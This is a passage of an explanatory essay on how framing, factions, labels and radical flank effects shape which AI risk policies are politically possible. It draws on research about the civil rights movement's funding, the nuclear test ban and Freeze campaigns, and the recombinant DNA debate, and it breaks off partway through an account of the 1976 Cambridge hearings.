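# How factions and their labels shape which AI risk policies are politically possible

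## What a frame, a faction and a radical flank are

AI regulation means the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, test and sell artificial intelligence. Many people who want more of it worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They disagree about what the danger is, what governments should do, and how hard to push. Some ask for moderate proposals, which let development continue under conditions, such as requiring companies to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, or let outside auditors inspect their work. Others want a halt to development or a ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks, though bills and officials define it differently.

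A movement's moderate and radical groups lobby the same people. Suppose a legislator would vote for an audit rule but not a ban, and activists gather outside her office to demand the ban. She may decide the audit rule is a sensible middle course and back it, or decide it is the first step in the activists' plan and drop it. Social scientists have studied versions of this situation since the 1970s, mostly in movements unrelated to AI, and their findings conflict. Some of the conflict is real, but a good deal of it arises because researchers measure different things under the same name.

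### Frames

The idea of a frame comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1974 described frames as "schemata of interpretation", the mental patterns people use to recognise and name what happens around them. The communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the definition that most later work uses. To frame an event is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

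Selecting which part of an outcome to mention can be enough to change what people choose. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Offered a programme that would save 200 for certain, or a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, 72 percent took the certain option. When the same option was described as one under which 400 people would die, only 22 percent took it. The problem was unfamiliar and there was nobody arguing the other side, so the experiment probably overstates what wording can do in a live political fight. Entman allows that someone with strong views on civil liberties might reject mandatory AIDS testing however a pollster words the question.

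Frames also shape debate by leaving options out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians argued over two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait lay outside what Entman calls "the bounds of acceptable discourse". Because journalists gave it little coverage, it gained too few supporters to pressure politicians into considering it. The AI debate could exclude options in the same way. Officials who argue only about how strict an audit should be won't consider a ban, and audits may be ignored if the debate narrows to a choice between a ban and no rules at all.

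Sociologists of social movements study frames that get people to act. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, describe such a frame as a way of presenting an issue that does three things at once. It offers a diagnosis of the problem and who is to blame, a remedy with a plan for reaching it, and a motive for joining in.

The tasks depend on one another. Benford and Snow report some evidence that a group's diagnosis narrows the range of remedies it finds reasonable. For example, someone who thinks the problem is AI companies hiding their test results will see an audit as a good remedy, while someone who thinks no company could control a superintelligent system will see it as paperwork. Much of the disagreement over remedies therefore comes from disagreement over diagnosis, which compromise on the wording of a bill won't settle.

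Benford found that activists in the American nuclear disarmament movement gave one another four kinds of reason for acting: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and action was a duty. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they felt that anything they did would work, and they relied on duty to keep going. Anyone who tells the public that AI may soon kill everybody faces the same difficulty.

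In this theory, a frame's success depends on how credible it is and how much it matters to the audience. Credibility depends partly on the messenger, which is why peace groups put a retired admiral and other former members of the defence establishment on their platforms. It also depends on consistency. The anti-abortion group Operation Rescue described its actions as nonviolent, and tactics that contradicted this limited its appeal. A frame tends to matter more to people when the problem is close to their everyday experience, so a union talking about layoffs probably has an advantage here over a researcher talking about loss of control.

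There is little evidence on how much frames affect results, considering how much theory has been written about them. Benford and Snow found only one systematic study, which compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. A well-developed diagnosis or remedy was the condition that recurred most often across the six routes to success, and no other condition appeared in more than three. That is encouraging for the theory, but the study covered only small local groups. A frame can also win for reasons that have little to do with how persuasive it is. Benford and Snow cite a history of the civil rights movement in which the "rights" frame beat its rivals because of who controlled funding, who had the favour of politicians and whom the authorities repressed.

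### Matching the message to the audience

A movement that wants allies has to connect its own frame with what those allies already believe. Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986) named four ways of doing this in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, drawing on fieldwork in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. The AI examples below are illustrations.

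- Bridging links two frames that are compatible but have no organisational connection. A group that wants independent tests of frontier AI and a nurses' union that wants independent tests of hospital software could campaign together for independent testing.
- Amplification strengthens a belief the audience already holds. A campaign for audits can lean on the old idea that nobody should mark their own exam.
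- Extension widens a frame to take in concerns that matter to possible recruits. A group that began with human extinction and then adds children's use of chatbots to its programme is extending its frame.
- Transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. Persuading people who see a chatbot as a consumer product to see it as a hazardous technology, more like a reactor than a phone, would be transformation.

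Bridging requires the least change from the partners, since each can keep its own account of the problem. Benford and Snow suspect it is among the most common strategies. Extension is riskier. It has set off disputes within movements about ideological purity, efficiency and turf, and in the early American labour movement, members extended the frame in ways their leaders disliked. A broad frame may reach more groups, but only if people can see how its parts connect. For example, a coalition that opposes extinction, job losses and data centres has to explain why these are one problem.

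### Factions, labels and the camps in the AI debate

Opponents also influence how the public sees a movement. They use counterframes, which present the issue in a way meant to discredit the movement's own frame. One example is the claim that large AI companies use safety rules to shut out small ones, which shifts attention from the danger of the technology to the self-interest of the people who warn about it. Movements can prepare for counterframes. Benford and Snow describe how Chinese student protesters in 1989 correctly expected the state to call them counterrevolutionary, so they kept their demands reformist and their conduct close to traditional ideas of devotion to the community.

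A frame dispute is a quarrel inside a movement over how to describe the problem, the remedy or the message. It can be about what is true or about what will persuade. For example, two people may both believe that superintelligence could kill everyone and still disagree about whether to say so to a senator. Benford studied disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, and concluded that such disputes both hurt and helped the movement.

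A lasting disagreement tends to produce factions, which are groups within a movement or policy debate that have their own aims, vocabulary, funders and allies. Factions can want different remedies without being enemies. The American movement against the death penalty, for example, has two factions that resemble the ban and audit camps. Abolitionists want to end capital punishment, while litigators try to save their clients one at a time. They use different techniques and argue for different remedies, but each recognises that it needs the other.

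A label is a short name for a camp or its cause, chosen by members or applied by others. It can convey a whole frame. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, argues that once most people accept a term such as "affirmative action", a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or confusing the audience. "Doomer" is a one-word counterframe because it presents the speaker's temperament as the problem. "AI safety" is a label that a camp chose for itself, and it is loose enough to cover anything from human extinction to bad medical advice. That looseness helps in building coalitions, but it can also lead to arguments over who the term belongs to.

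Six camps recur in AI politics:

- The AI safety camp consists of researchers and campaigners whose main concern is severe harm from advanced systems, including loss of human control.
- The AI ethics camp concentrates on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.
- Unions defend jobs, pay and workers' say over how employers use AI.
- Open-source groups are developers, companies and nonprofits that want AI models, or at least their trained weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), to be free to download and modify.
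- Industry accelerationists are executives, investors and engineers who want AI built quickly and see most regulation as the greater risk.
- Populists, on the left and the right, present AI as something that a wealthy elite is imposing on ordinary people.

Many people belong to more than one of these camps, and the camps do not form a single movement. Accelerationists mostly oppose regulation. Unions and open-source groups can be allies or opponents of the safety camp, depending on the bill.

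### Radical flanks

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose demands or tactics go further than those of its moderate members. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, distinguish between radical methods, radical demands, and radical rhetoric or ideology. Methods range from ordinary politics through nonviolent direct action to violence, and demands range from reform to revolution. Rhetoric and ideology can be more or less violent, exclusive and unwilling to compromise. A professor who testifies politely for a ban on superintelligence has a radical demand but moderate tactics, while a protester who chains himself to a laboratory door in support of an audit rule is using radical tactics for a moderate demand.

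The distinction between radical tactics and radical demands matters because they may have different effects. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments that varied the two separately. Radical tactics raised support for a moderate group, while radical demands made little difference. If that carries over to AI, a peaceful call for a ban would do little to raise or lower public support for groups that want audits. The participants were members of the public, though, and legislators, whose work involves reading bills, may pay more attention to demands.

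In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Haines ties whether a group is radical to how legitimate outside audiences consider its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A senator could therefore see a ban as radical while her voters see it as common sense.

A radical flank effect is any change, good or bad, that the flank causes in the support or success of the moderates. Two rival mechanisms could produce it. In the contrast effect, people compare the moderates with the radicals and find the moderates more reasonable than they otherwise would, so they identify with them more and support them more. In guilt by association, people see one movement, and their dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone in it. The moderates then seem more extreme, fewer people identify with them, and support falls. A survey can test these opposite predictions by comparing how extreme a moderate group seems to people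 who have just read about a radical one and to people who have not.

Whether radicals help moderates by contrast or hurt them by association probably depends on circumstances. Simpson and colleagues point out that people who learn about both groups in quick succession, as their participants did, may be more inclined to contrast them, and that a longer gap might let the bad impression of the radicals spread to the moderates. Moderates can encourage contrast by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals. According to research that Chenoweth and Schock cite, moderates in the Texas women's movement did this, and it helped them win over political elites. Opponents can encourage guilt by association by persuading the public that the two groups are really one. An accelerationist who calls everyone from auditors to abolitionists a "doomer" does this, whether or not they intend to.

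Contrast can also hurt the radicals. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) found in one of two experiments that they lost support when people saw them beside a moderate group. Radicals can also affect a campaign by routes other than public opinion. They may create a crisis that officials resolve by dealing with the moderates, or they may provoke a crackdown on everybody. Both can happen in the same campaign and cancel out. Chenoweth and Schock studied an extreme case, armed struggles that ran alongside 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006. They found no positive effect on success. Armed flanks were associated with lower popular participation, which was associated with failure.

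Historical cases can also mislead about cause and effect. Radicals sometimes escalate because the moderates are winning and the radicals want attention back. Someone who looks only at the outcome may wrongly conclude that the radicals helped the moderates succeed.

### What counts as success

A policy is politically possible if it can win enough support from the public and officials to be adopted. The range of such policies is commonly called the Overton window, after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. He developed the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to donors how an organisation that casts no votes could influence laws. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he arranged the options on any issue from least to most government interference, and politicians could safely back only those that society widely accepted. On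 that scale, an audit rule involves less interference than a ban.

The Overton window describes the limits of what is politically acceptable, and those limits can move. For ideas outside them, the Mackinac Center recommends research, compelling messages and coalitions. Campaigners often say that an extreme demand will move the window, but Overton's idea doesn't establish that. Showing that a demand for a ban makes an audit rule easier to pass would take separate evidence of a radical flank effect.

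That evidence can concern four different outcomes. After the protest outside the legislator's office, the public might think better of an organisation that campaigns for audits, more people might favour an audit law, officials might hold a hearing on the subject, or the law might pass. *Responsiveness in Urban Service Delivery* (Sharp, 1979) similarly distinguishes access, agenda, policy, output and impact as ways authorities respond to protest groups, and a group can win access without getting any of the others.

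Evidence that a radical flank affects one outcome doesn't show that it affects another. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics raised support for a moderate climate group, but for climate policy they could report only that support had not fallen. Haines measured donations to moderate civil rights organisations. Chenoweth and Schock class money as a short-term goal that researchers have often confused with a movement's final success. Dasch and colleagues attribute the field's mixed findings partly to researchers' use of different outcomes.

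American environmental politics illustrates the gap between getting attention and passing laws. Research on legislation from 1961 to 1990 found that protest through institutional channels brought more congressional hearings, but that protest had no direct effect on whether laws passed. *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004), a University of Washington article, describes a study that found each protest in a given year raised the number of pro-environmental bills passed by about 2.2 percent. In the same study, a bill's chance of passing was 75 percent better when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and more than 200 percent better in a congressional election year. The activists outside the legislator's office may well get the audit rule a hearing, but her vote is likely to depend more on which party controls the chamber and how soon she faces the voters.

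## 1950s to 1980s: civil rights funding and the nuclear freeze

The belief that radicals can help moderates owes a great deal to one study of donations. In the 1960s many Americans expected a "white backlash", in which Black militancy would frighten white supporters away from the whole civil rights movement. Haines tested that expectation by tracking donations in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988), which built on a 1984 article, and concluded that the militants had helped the mainstream organisations.

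### Donations to seven organisations

Haines gathered figures on the money that seven organisations received from outside supporters, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. He ranked the seven from moderate to radical:

- The National Urban League worked on jobs, training and housing.
- The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was the oldest group, with a mass membership.
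- The Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which had begun as the NAACP's legal arm, fought cases in court.
- The Southern Regional Council documented the abuses of segregation.
- The Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) was Martin Luther King's organisation of ministers.
- The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) pioneered the Freedom Rides, in which Black and white passengers rode together on southern buses.
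- The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) led many of the sit-ins and voter registration drives.

Morgan's 1990 review of the book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, summarises its figures for 1952 to 1970. The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957. The movement's total jumped during the 1960s, while the income of CORE and SNCC generally fell after 1965. Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* puts the growth in total giving during the early 1960s at roughly five to seven times the initial level, with moderates getting more of the new money than radicals.

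The NAACP and the Urban League raised more money as militancy grew, which suggests that white donors did not blame the whole movement for the militants. Haines took this as a positive radical flank effect, in which the radicals made the moderates look like the reasonable people to support.

Morgan reports that 46 percent of the income figures were estimated or missing, partly because SCLC and CORE would not open their full accounts. I think this is less of a problem for the main claim than it sounds, because that claim is about the moderates' income, and their records were fairly complete. The gaps are a bigger problem for any claim about how much the radicals lost. Morgan also objects that the income series leaves out the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whom Haines treats as part of the radical flank.

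The news agency JTA's 1966 report *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support; Charged with Anti-Semitism* shows the same pattern from the donors' side. It describes a two-week New York Times survey and includes figures or statements from several of the organisations.

| Organisation | Reported position in 1966 |
|---|---|
| National Urban League | Overall budget of $2.87 million |
| NAACP | Contributions at a new peak |
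| SCLC | Contributions below $1 million, against $1.5 million in 1965 |
| CORE | Contributions down "significantly" after February |
| SNCC | Contributions 40 to 45 percent below normal for the time of year |

CORE's trouble followed an openly antisemitic remark by an official of one of its New York chapters. Joseph Willen, who ran a federation of Jewish charities in the city, told the Times he had switched his support to the Urban League and another moderate fund. His switch resembles a contrast effect, though in only one donor. But King's SCLC lost a third or more of its contributions in the same year, although it remained committed to nonviolence. Some donors may have grouped it with the militants. Others may have become less supportive because the movement had come north. Alan Gartner, a former CORE official, said that people who had been generous when the cause was "helping Negroes down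 South" were less generous at home.

### Other reasons the money came

The contrast between radicals and moderates is one of several possible explanations for the surge in giving, and the simplest is sympathy. Dobson (2014), in *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement*, reports that few foundations were willing to fund civil rights before the 1960s. In mid-1963, television showed police in Birmingham, Alabama, attacking children with dogs and water cannon, and a gunman murdered Medgar Evers of the NAACP in Mississippi. Stephen Currier, who ran the Taconic Foundation, invited wealthy New Yorkers to a breakfast at the Carlyle Hotel to hear the heads of the main organisations. Pledges there and soon afterwards came to $565,000, and the joint fund raised about $1.6 million in all.

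Those donors were reacting to white violence against peaceful people, not to fear of Black radicals. The protests that exposed the violence were confrontational, but King had led the Birmingham campaign, and his organisation sits in the middle of Haines's ranking. Whether the breakfast money shows a radical flank effect therefore depends on whether King counts as part of the flank. Most white Americans probably thought he did in 1963, but few would have five years later, when they could compare him with Black Power.

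The joint fund also divided its money in a way that favoured moderates, whatever donors thought of them. John Lewis, then head of SNCC, recalled that Roy Wilkins of the NAACP was the main author of the formula, which was based on each group's existing budget. SNCC received $15,000, and every other group received at least $100,000. Tax status helped moderates too, because foundations preferred to give to registered charities, and the Legal Defense Fund was the only registered charity among the most important civil rights groups.

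Fear of riots is harder to separate from Haines's account, because he would count it as one of the ways a radical flank can work. The best evidence for its influence comes from the Ford Foundation, then the richest in the world. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds Ford's papers, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent of the foundation's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40 percent in 1970. By the end of that period the Urban League was getting just over $4 million a year, while none of the other five organisations in the archive's comparison came near $500,000. As riots peaked in 1967, uneasy Ford staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderates.

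However, Ford's shift had begun before that. Christopher Edley, its first Black programme officer, argued in 1965 that the foundation should help put the new Civil Rights Act into practice, and its new president, McGeorge Bundy, announced the change in August 1966. By contrast, according to Dobson, donations to Currier's fund began to fall off once Congress had passed the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, and the fund disbanded in 1966. If those donors had been giving to keep militants at bay, they had more reason to give after 1965 than before.

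Court victories do not explain well when large donors began funding civil rights groups. The Legal Defense Fund won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case against segregated schools, in 1954, but Jack Greenberg, one of its lawyers, remembered that in those years $100 was a big contribution and $1,000 a tremendous one. The Field Foundation, the Fund's largest foundation supporter in the 1950s, gave about $15,000 a year. *Brown* does help explain which groups large donors later chose, since the Ford Foundation's staff regarded the NAACP as a safe bet partly because of the case.

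*Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* cites the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli, who found that foundation giving to social movements had been growing since the early 1950s. Haines also counted government money, so federal anti-poverty programmes after 1964 probably account for part of the Urban League's later growth.

I think the funding record is good evidence against the backlash prediction, at least for donors, but weaker evidence that the radicals caused the increase. Other studies point in different directions. Chenoweth and Schock list scholars who thought Black Power made the public more accepting of nonviolent methods and of integration. *Waves of Contention*, which compares the civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, finds no positive effect from the radical flank. Biggs and Andrews studied 334 southern cities and found that the 1960 sit-ins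 brought existing organisations no substantial overall rise in membership. Northern donors and southern members are different audiences, so this doesn't contradict Haines, but it limits what his result can support.

### From donations to laws

Haines also cited the Civil Rights Act, the Voting Rights Act, an anti-poverty law and a law on federal aid to schools, which Congress passed in 1964 and 1965 during a racial crisis. These laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, so he argued that officials facing a choice between radical and moderate demands had chosen the moderate ones.

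The Watts riot and the Black Panther Party came too late to have had this effect. The riot broke out in Los Angeles five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act, and the party formed the following year. The radical flank in 1963 and 1964 consisted of mass civil disobedience and the Nation of Islam, a Black separatist organisation whose best-known speaker, Malcolm X, derided integration and nonviolence. Dobson thinks his speeches "almost certainly" made King look reasonable to white Americans, and Malcolm X himself said in 1965 that he hoped to make King's work easier. But nobody measured the effect of his speeches at the time, and President Kennedy's remarks in 1963 were about Birmingham and the Evers murder.

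Donations can also change what a movement asks for. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) traces how the Garland Fund, the NAACP's biggest funder in an earlier period, moved the organisation's attention from lynching to education. Higher income would look like success in Haines's figures even if the donor had changed the movement's agenda.

Activists could sometimes accept funders' money and keep their own agenda. In June 1961 Attorney General Robert Kennedy urged civil rights groups and foundations to shift effort from protests to registering Black voters. He expected registration to provoke less white violence and so take pressure off his brother's administration. The organisers, who knew the South better than he did, expected it to provoke at least as much. The groups accepted about $1 million from the resulting Voter Education Project between 1962 and 1964, and carried on with the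 sit-ins. The project covered a quarter of SNCC's budget in 1962. Foundations that would not pay for a sit-in could pay for "voter education" because tax law treated it as charitable work, even when the same students did both.

### SANE, the trespassers and the test ban

The division between moderates and radicals in the movement against nuclear weapons was partly deliberate. In 1957 American pacifists and liberals who wanted to stop nuclear tests decided that one organisation could not suit both. The liberals founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which published newspaper advertisements, organised local chapters and lobbied. The pacifists founded a direct-action group that soon became the Committee for Non-Violent Action. That August, on the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, police arrested eleven of its supporters for trespassing at the Nevada test site.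 In 1958 a pacifist crew set out to sail a small boat, the *Golden Rule*, into the American test zone in the Pacific, but the authorities stopped it at Honolulu.

Both groups' first demand was an end to nuclear testing. The trespassers therefore combined radical tactics with a fairly moderate immediate demand, which is the combination that raised support for moderates in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues. It is hard to say whether they had that effect here. The *Golden Rule* brought publicity and sympathy pickets, but the evidence for a flank effect is limited to chronology and memoirs, with no equivalent of Haines's income figures.

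SANE suffered more from a label. In 1960 it filled Madison Square Garden for a rally, and Senator Thomas Dodd accused one of the organisers of communist ties. SANE's leaders responded by barring communists from membership. The decision protected their access to politicians, but SANE lost chapters in New York, the support of the chemist Linus Pauling, and some of its most committed members. Its Cold War opponents had used a form of guilt by association that did not depend on anything the radical flank did.

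The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963, and the Senate approved it the next month by 80 votes to 19. SANE can fairly claim part of the credit. Its campaign against fallout had drawn wide attention to radioactive strontium in children's milk, and its co-founder Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and they had their own reasons to want an agreement. The protests had also not stopped the Soviet Union from resuming tests in 1961, after a pause of nearly three years.

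The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The governments had removed the fallout, which was the complaint that moved most people, but had left the arms race largely alone, and SANE's membership and public attention to nuclear weapons both declined.

### The Freeze campaign

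Public alarm returned at the end of the 1970s, as détente between the United States and the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal became the programme of the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign.

The freeze demand had two advantages over earlier ones. It was simple enough that voters who knew nothing about missile accuracy or warhead counts could have an opinion about it. It also required both sides to stop, which answered the oldest objection to peace campaigners, that they wanted their own country to disarm alone. Anyone who calls for a halt to frontier AI development faces a similar objection about foreign rivals.

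The simplicity came partly from the makeup of the movement, which included doctors, bishops, pacifists, socialists and arms control experts. *Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U.S. Society* observes that such a mixed movement needed a minimum consensus to protest together, and that this consensus was "inevitably moderate".

A much more radical flank appeared in September 1980, when eight Catholic activists, including the priest Daniel Berrigan and his brother Philip, a former priest, entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads and poured blood on documents. Over the next few years, others did the same at weapons plants and missile silos under the name Plowshares, and some received prison sentences of up to 18 years. Freeze organisers mostly kept to petitions, town meetings and elections.

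The Freeze grew quickly. In November 1980 voters in western Massachusetts backed it in 59 of 62 towns, including most of those that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day. On 12 June 1982 between 750,000 and a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. Two days later police arrested more than 1,600 people who had blocked the entrances to the nuclear powers' United Nations missions. That autumn the Freeze won in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, losing only in Arizona. About 60 percent of those who voted on it were in favor.

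Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a Freeze resolution 204 to 202. In May 1983, with more Democrats in the chamber, the House passed one 278 to 149, but by then members had amended it so that the freeze would lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile of the kind a freeze would have stopped. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set aside a Freeze amendment from Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield.

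The campaign won the support of a large majority of the public and a majority in the House, but it did not change the law. Even if the House had passed the resolution in its original wording, it would only have been advisory, because a freeze needed a president willing to negotiate it and a Soviet government willing to sign. Public support was also broad but shallow. Polls found that around seven in ten Americans favoured a freeze, but the figure dropped sharply when the question mentioned possible Soviet cheating. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed the Freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan. The campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

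There is little sign that Plowshares helped or hurt the Freeze. The Freeze was already so moderate in tone and so popular that it had little need of a more radical group for contrast. Its opponents found it more useful to link it to Moscow than to Plowshares.

### How officials absorbed the message

The Reagan administration first argued against the Freeze, then adopted much of its language. In April 1982 Reagan said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people who protested against nuclear war that he was with them. His administration backed a rival Senate resolution, sponsored by Henry Jackson and John Warner, which called for a freeze only after both sides had cut their arsenals to equal and much lower levels. It also renamed the strategic arms talks START, replacing the word "limitation" with "reduction". Reagan could now say that the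 Freeze did not go far enough, because it would leave thousands of weapons in place while he wanted to remove them.

Reagan agreed with the movement that nuclear war was an intolerable danger, but he proposed instead that the United States first build the new weapons and then bargain them away.

In late 1982 Reagan also suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating sincere supporters of the Freeze, although the FBI's inquiry did not find that the Soviet Union controlled the movement. In March 1983 he announced research into missile defence, which critics soon called "Star Wars". The plan gave people who feared nuclear war a hope of protection that did not depend on a treaty.

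On a smaller scale, a member of Congress could similarly vote for the amended resolution, tell constituents that he had supported the Freeze, and vote for the MX three weeks later. The political scientist David Meyer argues in his history of the campaign that this happened to the movement more generally, as politicians took up the Freeze, softened it, and left the activists with less and less control over what it meant.

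### Whether the Freeze changed Reagan's policy

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to the treaty.

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, gives the protesters a large share of the credit. He points to the shift in Reagan's language, the opening of strategic talks in June 1982, and what officials later admitted. Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser, recalled taking the Freeze seriously because it could undermine support in Congress for new weapons and hurt Reagan in the 1984 election. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who studied several periods of protest, also concluded that protest helped bring American presidents to the negotiating table. Some of the pressure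 came through Congress, where moderate Democrats demanded more flexible arms control positions in exchange for their votes on the MX missile.

Other accounts credit Reagan himself. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades and wanted to abolish them, so he needed no persuading about the goal. Beth Fischer dates his change of approach to around the start of 1984, after a NATO exercise that may have alarmed Soviet leaders and more than a year before Gorbachev took power. Conservative writers credit the military build-up, which they say forced the Soviet Union to give way. Under any of these accounts, it is hard to imagine a treaty in 1987 without Gorbachev.

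I think the Freeze influenced the timing and tone of arms talks more than the content of the agreements. It probably led the administration to negotiate sooner and to talk about reductions in a way that was hard to take back. But American and Soviet weapons programmes continued, and neither the 1987 treaty nor the later START treaty was a freeze.

Reagan's "zero option" suggests that officials who adopt a movement's message can face consequences they did not intend. He proposed it in November 1981, during huge protests in western Europe against new American missiles. The United States would deploy none of them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of the officials behind the proposal liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse. Six years later Gorbachev accepted something very close to it, and the administration would have found it awkward to back out of an offer it had been repeating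 since 1981. The public pressure had come more from the European movement than from the Freeze.

### Quarrels inside the movement

The Freeze campaign kept its public demand simple, but its supporters argued constantly about the wider politics behind it. Planning for the June 1982 rally nearly broke down over how much leadership Black and other minority groups should have, and over whether to connect disarmament to racism and American military intervention abroad. Moderates feared a longer list of demands would shrink the crowd, while many others thought a movement that did not address those subjects was not worth joining.

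Robert Benford's 1993 study is the most careful look at quarrels of this kind. He took part in the disarmament movement in Austin, Texas, during the 1980s, interviewed activists and collected their documents, and then examined the disputes that came up between and within its groups. He sorted them into three types:

- Diagnostic disputes were about what the problem was and who had caused it. Activists agreed that nuclear war was the danger, but some blamed the technology and the momentum of the arms race, while others blamed capitalism, American foreign policy or moral failure.
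- Prognostic disputes were about the remedy. People who blamed the arms race could be satisfied with a bilateral freeze, but people who blamed the economic system saw it as a minor repair.
- Frame resonance disputes were about presentation. The two sides might agree on the facts and the goal, and still argue over whether a slogan, a speaker or a piece of street theatre would put ordinary Texans off.

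The main conflict was between radicals, who wanted to connect the bomb to militarism and economic injustice, and moderates, who wanted to focus on the weapons themselves and look respectable. Moderates who lost a dispute about presentation could carry on, because the next leaflet could be different. Disputes about what caused the problem were harder to settle, because each side's remedy depended on its answer.

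Benford concluded that these disputes both hurt and helped the movement. They took up time that small volunteer groups could not spare, and drove some people out. They could also bind members more closely to their own faction and push groups towards a division of labour, with one lobbying for the Freeze while another camped outside a weapons plant. That suggests quarrels do the least damage when each faction has its own organisation, as the pacifists and liberals had in 1957. The study covers only Austin, a university town and the capital of a conservative state, and it examines effects on the movement. It offers little evidence on whether the arguments there changed anyone's mind in Congress.

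## 1974 to 2004: genetic engineering and the European moratorium

Disarmament activists disagreed about how to describe the danger they opposed, but with genetic engineering, the scientists who did the work described the danger first, as microbes escaping from laboratories. For some years, few people offered a competing account. When companies began selling genetically modified (GM) food in the 1990s, shoppers and farmers had other questions, and the rules based on the scientists' account addressed few of them.

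### Asilomar and the laboratory frame

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Paul Berg of Stanford University held off on a line of experiments with a tumour virus after a colleague warned that it might endanger laboratory workers.

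In July 1974 Berg, David Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories conceded that they were judging potential risk and had few data on whether the hazards were real. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

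In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Most accepted the position in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) that work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, researchers had to wear lab coats and not eat or smoke at the bench. The riskiest needed airlocks, showers, filtered exhaust air and weakened bacteria that could not spread outside. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American recombinant DNA research, issued similar guidelines and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. The AI companies that received the 2023 open letter asking for a pause had no funder with this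 power over them.

This frame had a clear problem (a microbe might escape), cause (poor laboratory practice) and remedy (better containment). Scientists could also test how large the risk was. Within a few years, experience suggested that it was small, and the NIH relaxed its rules.

But the frame left a great deal out. The Asilomar statement gave one sentence to the problems that might follow large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Ownership was missing too, although Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in 1974. The method's inventors, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, both signed the 1974 letter, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and they gave the public little say over which risks were acceptable.

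### Cambridge and the courts

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, demanded a say in the decision when Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA in 1976. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, held public hearings where biologists contradicted one another in front of television cameras. He complained that scientists were spending public money on work that the public could not question. The city council asked the universities to suspend the riskier experiments and referred the matter to a board of residents, which included a nurse, a physician and a structural engineer.

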